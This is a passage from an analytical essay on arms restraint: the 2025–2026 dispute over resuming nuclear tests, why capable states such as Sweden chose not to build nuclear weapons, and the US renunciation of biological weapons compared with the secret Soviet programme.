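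Opponents, including the experts in Losey's *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (2025), reply that the United States has the most to lose if everyone tests. They argue that its rivals would learn more from new tests, since it has carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, against China's 45. The New York Times, in *Trump's call to resume nuclear testing after decades*, adds that Russia and China could probably test sooner, because the United States has made few serious preparations. Kimball, in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2026), notes that the American weapons laboratories have confirmed year after year that they see no technical need for explosive tests. If that is right, abstaining is better for the United States even if the accusations are true, because a few concealed Chinese tests would hurt it less than open testing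 by everyone.

On 31 October 2025 the United States cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting the test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inside ACA*. Within two weeks President Vladimir Putin had reacted to Trump's directive by telling his security advisers to assess how Russia could restart testing, according to The Washington Times (2025). New START, the last treaty limiting the number of deployed American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Kimball describes an internal planning document from that month in which the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, aimed to carry out the directive before the end of 2028. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said it was particularly alarmed by American statements that preparations for tests had begun, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti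 (2026).

The United States has also taken some steps towards checking for nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites. Jill Hruby, then the head of the NNSA, had suggested something similar in 2023: the United States, Russia and China would bring radiation detectors to one another's permitted experiments, which stop short of a chain reaction. Such visits could not establish what happened in June 2020, but they would make future cheating harder at the sites they covered.

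By mid-November 2026 the United States had still not carried out a nuclear explosion. On 15 November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, said that Moscow was keeping to its testing moratorium and would respond if the Americans tested (Vedomosti, 2026). Each government now says it will test if the other does, and the American government says Russia already has.

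## Countries that could have built nuclear weapons and did not

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he kept trying because he was "haunted by the feeling" that, without success, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). There were at most seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb, and India, which had tested a single device. Today there are nine, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

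Kennedy's numbers came from a secret memorandum in which his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated how soon each country could test a bomb and how much it wanted one. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) gives his estimates. In June 1963, American intelligence agencies listed eight candidates of their own in *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). The government kept the names secret until 2026. The table compares McNamara's estimates for those eight countries with what they did.

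| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | US treaty ally in 1963 | Built a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | No | Yes |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Yes | No |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | No | Yes |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | No | No |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | No | Yes |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Yes | No |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Yes | No |
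| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Yes | No |

Technical ability poorly predicted which countries would build nuclear weapons. Canada was closer to a bomb than any other country on the list of candidates except China, but never made one. Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite not being on the list.

### How many countries tried

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one (another summary of the same paper gives sixteen), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

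About two-thirds of the countries that explored nuclear weapons never acquired them, but more than half of those that launched a programme succeeded. Most governments that held back did so early, before they had laboratories and officials with a stake in continuing.

Other counts differ because the categories are vague. In Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), a country "considers" the bomb if its leaders explore whether to acquire one, and "pursues" it once there is an active programme. Historians can easily disagree about whether a few secret studies count as considering the bomb or pursuing it. *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation* (Müller and Schmidt, 2010) uses the broader term "nuclear weapon activities". *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, counts about 31 to 38 programmes undertaken or considered, most of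 them later abandoned.

People also disagree about how many countries have given up a nuclear arsenal. Our World in Data leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons on their territory. Schiff (2025), in *Nonproliferation and the Budapest Memorandum*, thinks they should be counted along with South Africa.

These totals don't measure how many countries could have built a bomb, since some of the 31 lacked the means and some capable countries never looked into it. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) cites an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build one in a crash programme. Fewer than ten had done so, so the matching argument is wrong as a prediction about every capable state.

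### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kennedy had said "unless we are successful", and governments then acted to slow the spread. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground, which McNamara expected to make a first bomb more expensive. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members without nuclear weapons from developing them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*. The treaty exempts the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had already tested nuclear weapons, but Article VI obliges these five to work towards disarmament.

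The other members get access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange for letting the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting material to weapons. Any member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests require withdrawal. Membership grew from 57 states at the end of 1970 to 191, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). They also note the failures: Iraq and Iran ran secret programmes as members, and North Korea left. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

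Sagan explains why a government that trusts nobody might still sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It faces a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. It would like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but if it builds a bomb, they probably will too. It is therefore willing to abstain as long as they do, and inspections give it some warning if one of them cheats.

Knox and Squassoni say that most observers give the treaty much of the credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a civilian nuclear programme makes a state more able to build a bomb, but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. Governments created many of these obstacles because they feared that nuclear power would spread the bomb, so the fear was partly a "self-defeating prophecy".

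The political scientist John Mueller thinks efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons achieved little. *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)* (lukeprog, 2019) summarises his view that most leaders who considered the bomb found it dangerous, distasteful, expensive and likely to anger the neighbours. American intelligence analysts reached a partly similar view in 1985. They concluded that the incentives to build a bomb had been weaker than their predecessors had thought, but they also credited the Non-Proliferation Treaty and related controls. The two explanations are hard to separate because sanctions and inspections themselves weaken the incentive to build a bomb. In both explanations, what other governments did and promised affected the decision.

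The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised President Lyndon Johnson after China's first nuclear test in 1964, thought an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably start a chain reaction, leading Pakistan, Israel and Egypt to decide to build their own. India tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan followed. Israel had built its bomb before India's test. Japan never built one, and neither did Egypt, even though its main enemy, Israel, had the bomb. Egypt is weak evidence that governments can choose not to match a rival, though, because it had asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear arms and both refused. In 1966, American analysts thought Egypt would need substantial outside help to make its own.

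### Three explanations of why states build

Sagan compares three models of why states build nuclear weapons. In the security model, a state builds them to counter a foreign threat that it cannot meet in any other way. George Shultz, an American secretary of state, summarized this as "Proliferation begets proliferation." The model uses the matching argument to explain why states build the weapons, but it allows a weaker state to rely on an ally's nuclear weapons instead of building its own.

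In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians want the bomb for their own purposes, such as budgets or votes, and use foreign threats to win support. In the norms model, governments build or refuse to build the bomb because of what having it would symbolize about their country. Sagan compares some weapons to national airlines, which poor countries set up because a modern state is supposed to have one. What the bomb symbolizes can change. Having it marked France as a great power in the 1960s, but in the 1990s it would have associated Ukraine with Iraq and North Korea.

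Sagan thinks the security model is popular partly because, once a state has built a bomb, scholars tend to assume that a threat caused it, look back for that threat, and rely too heavily on what the state's leaders said about their own motives.

His main example is India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962. When China tested a bomb two years later, India neither started a crash programme nor consistently sought a guarantee from a nuclear power. Officials and scientists argued for years before Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a test in 1974, during a recession and a railway strike. Her defence minister heard about it only about ten days beforehand, and the armed forces had no chance to say how such a weapon would fit their plans. Public support for her rose by a third in the following month.

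Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, replies that security concerns drove the politics. After the Chinese test, Gandhi's predecessor asked the superpowers for protection and told his chief nuclear scientist to shorten the time India would need to make a nuclear explosive. India never got guarantees it found satisfactory, and American pressure during its 1971 war with Pakistan strengthened the case for a bomb.

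Both accounts seem partly right. The Chinese threat kept India considering a bomb, and domestic politics probably had a lot to do with when it tested one. But India spent ten years without a bomb beside a rival that had one. China threatened to open a second front during India's 1965 war with Pakistan but never did. For India, at least, waiting was much less dangerous than the argument that states must match their rivals implies.

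### Protection by an ally

A defender of the matching argument can answer that most of the countries that abstained could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. The 1963 list supports this, since all four American allies on it abstained and three of the four countries without such an alliance built the bomb. If this protection explains why countries abstained, the argument still applies to great powers, which have no stronger ally to rely on. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have nuclear weapons.

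President Park Chung-hee of South Korea sought nuclear weapons because he feared losing American protection, and the United States stopped him by threatening to withdraw more of it. He began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, as the United States was withdrawing one of its two divisions from South Korea. He arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials, alert after the Indian test, warned him that he was putting the whole alliance at risk. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French purchase early the next year.

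Taiwan fits the pattern less well. It started a programme in the 1960s, after China's test, and the United States pressed it to stop in the 1970s. The United States then ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, and weapons-related work continued. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and the US government made Taiwan close its main research reactor. Taiwan thus gave up the option under pressure from a country no longer bound by treaty to defend it. lukeprog wonders whether the world would be better off if Taiwan had a bomb to deter China. Taiwan has remained self-governing without one, but China has grown far stronger since then and still claims the island.

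An alliance with the United States doesn't always stop a country from building nuclear weapons. Britain and France both built them while allied with the United States. They doubted that it would risk its own cities to defend theirs once Soviet missiles could reach it, and they also cared about their standing as great powers.

### Sweden

Sweden is the best test of the objection about allies, because it could have built a bomb, was close to the Soviet Union and was officially neutral. Its defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for a Swedish bomb, and planners later considered an arsenal of about a hundred small weapons, partly for use against an invasion fleet. American analysts judged in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) that if Sweden decided on a programme in 1963, it could probably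 explode a device by 1965 or 1966.

Sweden never decided to build nuclear weapons. The governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's organisation campaigned against the bomb. Around 1960 the government compromised by allowing research into protection against nuclear weapons and putting off the question of building them. Though meant for protection, this research taught Swedish scientists a lot about how to make a bomb. Public opinion meanwhile turned heavily against building one, and many officers came to prefer spending the money on aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

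The Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear weapons while Sweden was deciding whether to build its own, so Soviet restraint can't explain why Sweden abstained. The 1963 test ban treaty still allowed underground tests, and Swedish officers complained that the Soviet Union could use them to perfect the small weapons most likely to threaten Sweden. The Soviet Union thus met every condition about a rival in the argument that governments must match their rivals, yet the Swedish government chose not to build. It could do so partly because it had kept the option of building later, which made abstaining less risky.

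But Sweden was less alone than it claimed. It secretly prepared to cooperate with NATO countries in wartime, and in 1960 the US government made it policy to be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack as part of a NATO or UN response. Westberg (2016), in *Säkerhet utan alliansfrihet* (Security Without Non-Alignment), calls it a mistake to think that Sweden had consistently stayed out of military alignments since 1814. Swedish leaders could reasonably expect the United States to intervene if the Soviet Union invaded.

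Sweden's expectation of help was much weaker than the promise given to West Germany or Japan, since it had no treaty to invoke, and Britain and France had found even a treaty insufficient. So restraint does not require formal protection by a nuclear ally, but Sweden's case doesn't show what a capable state would do if it expected no help at all.

### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa built six atomic bombs and then destroyed them. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the country had needed a deterrent against Soviet expansion, particularly after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975, and that the threat had since passed. Sagan questions this explanation because research began in 1971 and the prime minister approved the construction of explosive devices in 1974, before the Cuban troops arrived. The mining and nuclear industries had backed the project, supposedly for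 peaceful blasting, and the first device was too big for an aircraft to carry.

In September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling South Africa's bombs. His government later burned the programme's records. Sagan infers that it feared leaving the weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. Farago counters that the armed forces' engineering organisation took over the programme in 1978 and redesigned the bomb, and that keeping the bomb out of untrustworthy hands was itself a security aim. South Africa came to no harm by disarming, but its enemies were withdrawing at the time, so its case is little evidence of what happens when a country gives up a bomb under threat.

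Ukraine had some 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory in 1991 and gave them up in exchange for the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukrainians had reason to conclude that they had traded something valuable for a promise nobody enforced. However, Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine lacked the time and money to turn the warheads into a usable force, which both Russia and the United States opposed. It is hard to say whether a Ukrainian bomb would have prevented the war or brought on an earlier one. Still, the case is a serious warning to any state considering trading a weapon for assurances alone.

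### Radiological weapons

Great powers have also passed up radiological weapons, even though they had no ally to provide them. These weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, to kill people or make an area unusable. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, traces programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Iraq, and possibly one in Egypt. At least three states tested such weapons, but there is no evidence that any state deployed them.

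The early history of radiological weapons looks like the start of an arms race. British and American commanders feared that Germany would use radioactive material against the Normandy landings and took precautions. Some people regarded the weapons' development as horrific but inevitable. After the war, American interest prompted Soviet research, though the Americans paid little attention to any foreign radiological threat. The American and Soviet governments later drafted a treaty banning the weapons, but it failed to win enough international support.

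The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all decided against radiological weapons without a ban or inspections. All three had nuclear bombs by 1952, which did most of what radiological weapons were meant to do, and did it better. Effective radiological weapons would also have needed large quantities of materials that were hard to produce. This is evidence against the idea that states build every terrible weapon they can, but it barely weakens the argument that they must match their rivals, which concerns only decisive weapons. It also shows that officials can mistake a mediocre weapon for a decisive one while it is still new. Russia's plan for a nuclear-powered torpedo with an especially radioactive payload may yet revive interest in radiological weapons.

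### Iran, Europe and South Korea since 2025

In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that has no nuclear weapons. After the 1979 revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini cut back the nuclear programme, which he considered contrary to Islam. According to Farago, Iran's leaders revived it during the 1980s war with Iraq, when Iraq was attacking Iran with chemical weapons and much of the world ignored it. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* lists Iran as the only country to have pursued the bomb recently.

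Governments have long considered using force to stop a rival instead of matching its weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union rejected the idea of a joint strike. Other governments could draw opposite lessons from the attacks on Iran. They could conclude that a state without a bomb is vulnerable, since North Korea, which has about 60 warheads by SIPRI's estimate, has not been attacked. Or they could conclude that a state trying to build a bomb may be attacked before it is ready. Nuclear weapons do not fully protect the states that have them, either. India struck air and missile bases in nuclear-armed Pakistan in May 2025.

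The war also helped prevent agreement at the treaty's review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities, which had been under international inspection. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

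Like Iran, the five recognised nuclear powers were an obstacle to agreement. They worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames their reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. The treaty's rules remain in force without a conference document, and members still expressed general support for them. But it is harder to persuade other countries to keep their side of the bargain when the nuclear powers are expanding their arsenals.

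In Europe, doubts about American protection have mostly led governments to look for another protector. According to SIPRI, Germany and several other states want arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said he had ordered an increase in French warheads. Sweden joined NATO in 2024. Tytti Erästö, a SIPRI researcher, told the German broadcaster DW that Swedish and Finnish nuclear policy had changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine and the two countries joined the alliance.

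Public support for a national bomb is higher in South Korea than in any other American ally, and many recent polls show a majority in favour. Farago warns the United States not to assume that democracy or international norms will stop an ally that faces a growing nuclear threat from building a bomb, and notes that Washington has worked hard to reassure Seoul. South Korea has an advanced nuclear industry, and North Korea is making more bomb material every year. So far the South Korean government has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and relied on the American security guarantee.

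## Biological weapons: one side renounces, the other continues

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or natural poisons to harm people, animals or crops. In November 1969 the United States gave them up without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. Within about two years, Soviet leaders secretly approved the largest biological weapons programme any country has ever had. This contrast is close to a natural experiment on the matching argument. The United States had no stronger ally to protect it, so its restraint needs a different explanation from West Germany's or Japan's. One of its main reasons for thinking it could do without biological weapons was that it had thousands of nuclear weapons.

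### The wartime programmes

Like the Manhattan Project, the American biological weapons programme began out of fear of Germany. During the Second World War, Britain, Canada and the United States worked on biological weapons so that they could retaliate if Germany used them first. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), conclude that the Allies thought German work was more advanced than it was. Hitler had forbidden offensive research, and although the SS did some anyway, Germany never had a usable weapon. The Allies also seem not to have known how much work Japan was doing. Japan is the only country that has used biological weapons on a large scale, in its war against China.

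Cross and Carus also doubt that the reports about Germany drove the American decision. They think officials accepted poorly sourced intelligence because it justified a programme that influential scientific advisers already wanted. The American advisers included George Merck, who ran the drug company Merck, and the bacteriologist Ira Baldwin. Frederick Banting, one of the discoverers of insulin, played a similar part in Canada. The advisers saw that microbes might in theory make weapons, but they had only vague ideas of how an army would use them.

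The United States kept its biological weapons programme for 24 years after the surrender of Germany, the enemy that had justified it. The atomic bomb project also continued after Germany surrendered.

### Nixon's decision

By 1969 the US Army had a biological weapons research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a factory for the weapons in Arkansas. The public was uneasy about chemical and biological weapons. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near a site in Utah where the Army tested nerve gas. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of declassified papers, begins with a memorandum in which the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, recommended an immediate review of both kinds of weapon. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, recommended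 that President Richard Nixon order one.

Officials struggled to say what biological weapons were for. They were poorly suited to stopping an advancing army, because a disease takes days to disable anyone, nobody can be sure how far it will spread, and a contagious one might come back to the country that released it. American trials in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could affect very large areas, so officials mainly doubted whether a commander could rely on them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep some capability.

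The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled asking him about keeping some biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, also argued that the United States benefited because nuclear weapons were too expensive for most states. If it pioneered a cheap way to kill on a similar scale, states that could never have built a hydrogen bomb could copy the results. On this view, an American programme would make the country less safe even if no rival reacted to it.

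Nixon announced his decision on 25 November 1969. The formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, told officials to stop speaking of "chemical and biological warfare" as one subject. The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if deterrence failed, but it would confine its biological programme to defensive research, such as work on vaccines. Nixon therefore accepted a version of the matching argument for chemical weapons and rejected it for biological ones.

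Nixon's officials asked what an American biological weapon would be good for, whereas Truman had asked only whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They concluded, in effect, that the United States would do better to abstain whatever the Soviet Union did, as in game C of the worked example, so Nixon did not need a Soviet promise. The Army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, and the government turned part of Fort Detrick over to cancer research.

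### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed this at first but changed its mind in 1971. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the final text the Americans and Soviets negotiated left out two important parts of the British draft: a ban on research and provisions for inspecting sites. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

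The Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Verification would have been difficult in any case, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. A country can also develop a biological weapon without doing anything that other countries are bound to notice, such as the test explosion that Fermi and Rabi had relied on.

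American officials could accept a ban that nobody could enforce because they had already decided to abstain. They gave up nothing they wanted to keep, and the ban might discourage other countries. The lack of enforcement also appealed to Soviet leaders. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, lists the high probability of keeping a programme secret among their reasons for going ahead. Members later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing American defence work and commercial secrets.

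### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but in the late 1960s the programme was doing badly. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, said the military command considered closing it down. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, which was also one of Nixon's reasons for renouncing biological weapons. Soviet biology was also weak. For decades Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and his opponents could do serious work only by hiding in institutes for physics and chemistry.

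The Soviet leadership then decided to greatly expand the programme, using new genetic engineering techniques. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971, and Leitenberg at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Convention. Much of the work took place in a new organisation called Biopreparat, which claimed to be a civilian enterprise but reported to the General Staff. The programme also included laboratories under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. In total, it had 40 to 50 facilities and employed tens of thousands of people. At least seven or eight factories were ready to begin mass production if a major war seemed near.

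Very few people knew the programme's purpose. It had a higher classification than the nuclear programme because it was about to break a treaty. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the armed forces meant to use what Biopreparat was making.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it, and some independent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, Meselson, went to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed and led the team that in 1994 published proof of an airborne leak.

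Western governments learned the size of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main institutes, defected to Britain. It was about ten times larger than they had suspected. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to shut it down. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew about it. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to keep up the deception.

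Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it. That September Russia agreed to let American and British officials visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks on access until the talks lapsed in 1996. The three main military laboratories remain closed to outsiders. Under Vladimir Putin, the Russian government again denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

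Intelligence alone failed badly as a means of verification. According to Cross and Carus, a former director of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. The third premise of the matching argument, that nobody can check a rival's promise, was true of biological weapons for about twenty years. Anyone who predicted in 1972 that the Soviet Union would build biological weapons whatever it declared would also have been right.

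### Whether Moscow thought the United States was cheating

Until 1969 Soviet officials were right to believe that the United States had a biological weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst and diplomat, found a reference to a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that reviewed evidence of a large American chemical and biological effort and called for corresponding preparations. He could not obtain the decree itself.

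Nixon's announcement did not convince the Soviets that the American work had stopped. Reporters watched the Army destroy its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to the buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, but he complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that the KGB had told all of them in briefings that the Americans were still developing weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude.

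The American government had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research to mislead Soviet scientists. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how the deception continued after Nixon's announcement. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, was one of the channels for a false story that the United States had kept a hidden biological weapons programme. The White House and the CIA did not know about these messages until early 1971, and the government had stopped them by the middle of that year.

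The dates fit the idea that this deception influenced the Soviet expansion. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the programme and think it may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. The Bangor Daily News goes further, reporting that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so. But in the sentence it quotes from the book, this only "may have" happened. Leitenberg notes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American messages. Papers from the time of the decision would be much better evidence, but they are still secret.

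The expansion also has a good explanation that does not depend on American deception. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a rising member of the Academy of Sciences and an adviser to the Politburo, wanted to rebuild Soviet biology after Lysenko. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum on the need to use the new biology for weapons. Colleagues remembered him saying that the leadership would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed credited Ovchinnikov with securing the funding. Several said he had no personal interest in weapons.

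Ovchinnikov's main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and needed a reason to continue it. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to the Ministry of Defence, whose officers habitually copied whatever technology the Americans developed. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the armed forces win funding. A claim that the Americans were secretly building genetically engineered weapons would therefore have been very useful to Smirnov and Ovchinnikov, and hard for anyone else to disprove.

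Between 1971 and 1992, Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme, because it did not exist. Soviet officials explained the failure by saying that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies. The Soviet Union was hiding its own programme behind a civilian enterprise at the time, which may have made this explanation easier to believe.

CISSM's *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era* describes an almost continuous Soviet campaign, from 1949 to 1988, of false accusations that the United States had used biological weapons. Some senior Soviet officials must have known how unreliable these claims were. But the people who invented them did not necessarily plan the armed forces, and an official can lie about one American programme while fearing another.

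The American deception probably made the expansion easier to justify, but Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and the General Staff might well have got their programme without it. The episode also shows an often overlooked weakness of unverifiable promises. Without inspections, the United States could not prove that it was keeping its word, so a few false messages could undo whatever reassurance its restraint had offered.

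### What the Soviet Union gained and the United States lost

Historians have identified very little that the Soviet Union gained. Its bombers could not carry the weapons to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence that it ever had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. The likely targets were therefore in Europe and on its periphery. In 1990 Soviet stockpiles still contained none of the genetically modified strains that had justified the expansion.

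It is unclear how Soviet commanders meant to use the weapons. Former scientists guessed that the targets were the survivors of a nuclear war, or China, with its much larger population. Cross and Carus think there is so little evidence of a military doctrine that there may not have been one. The weapons also could not deter anybody, because a deterrent works only if enemies know about it, and Soviet leaders could not reveal the weapons without admitting that they had broken the Convention.

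Soviet biologists probably gained the most from the program, because a second decree in 1974 extended support for biotechnology to medicine, farming and industry. But the program also caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government lied about it to Western governments for years, which did damage when Gorbachev badly needed their trust.

Secrecy also made the research worse. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), reviewed by Nolan (2015) in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, compares the American and Soviet programmes. It stresses tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working alongside others and cannot get from a manual. Soviet scientists could rarely talk to colleagues, even in their own laboratories. KGB officers reported on the scientists' progress, and some scientists falsified results or followed orders they knew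 would fail. They did better the few times the authorities relaxed the rules. The American programme had similar trouble in its early, most secretive years, and improved once its scientists could consult outsiders.

Because making biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge, a rival that breaks a promise will probably need years to turn laboratory results into a weapon, which gives other countries time to react. But a country that has disbanded its own teams loses their skills quickly, so it would also need years to follow.

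The United States does not seem to have lost anything it needed by giving up biological weapons. The Soviet Union never used them against it or its allies, and no one has shown that Soviet leaders got their way in any crisis because of these weapons. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the two countries never went to war with each other. If they had, the Soviet weapons might have killed a great many people in Europe, where NATO countries were poorly prepared for them.

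An American arsenal would have done little to prevent that, though, because a stock of germs does not protect anyone from infection. Nixon's order allowed research on vaccines, protective equipment and early detection, which do protect people. The United States also had nuclear weapons for retaliation. In the terms of the worked example, the payoff for abstaining alone was about as good as the payoff if both sides had built, and perhaps better.

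The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme even after Pasechnik's defection revealed how much the Soviet Union was doing. It hadn't known this for most of the 1970s and 1980s, which could explain its restraint in those years. President George H. W. Bush and his officials responded to the news by putting pressure on Gorbachev and Yeltsin. They did not get full access, but the pressure and later Western aid helped open the laboratories of Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry, which switched to civilian work.

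A country without nuclear weapons could not have been so relaxed, because it would have had no comparable threat to make against a biological attacker. A hostile neighbour's programme might have looked much more frightening. The American case shows that a state can safely forgo a weapon when it already has a better one for the same purpose, as the great powers did with radiological weapons.

### How many countries have had programmes

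Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries that have had biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century. Seven had them between the world wars. The number of active programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Most programmes were small, with fewer than a hundred people, and never produced an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have been able to spread biological agents on a large scale.

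The peak came several years after Nixon's decision and just after the Convention took effect, which counts against the view that renunciation sets an example. The Convention may have discouraged some governments, but it did not stop all of them, and several of the remaining programmes ended only when the governments running them fell.

In its April 2025 compliance report, the US government expressed concerns related to biological weapons about only four countries. It said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, judged that Iran still intended to research and develop biological agents for offensive purposes, and said that some Chinese activities raised concerns.

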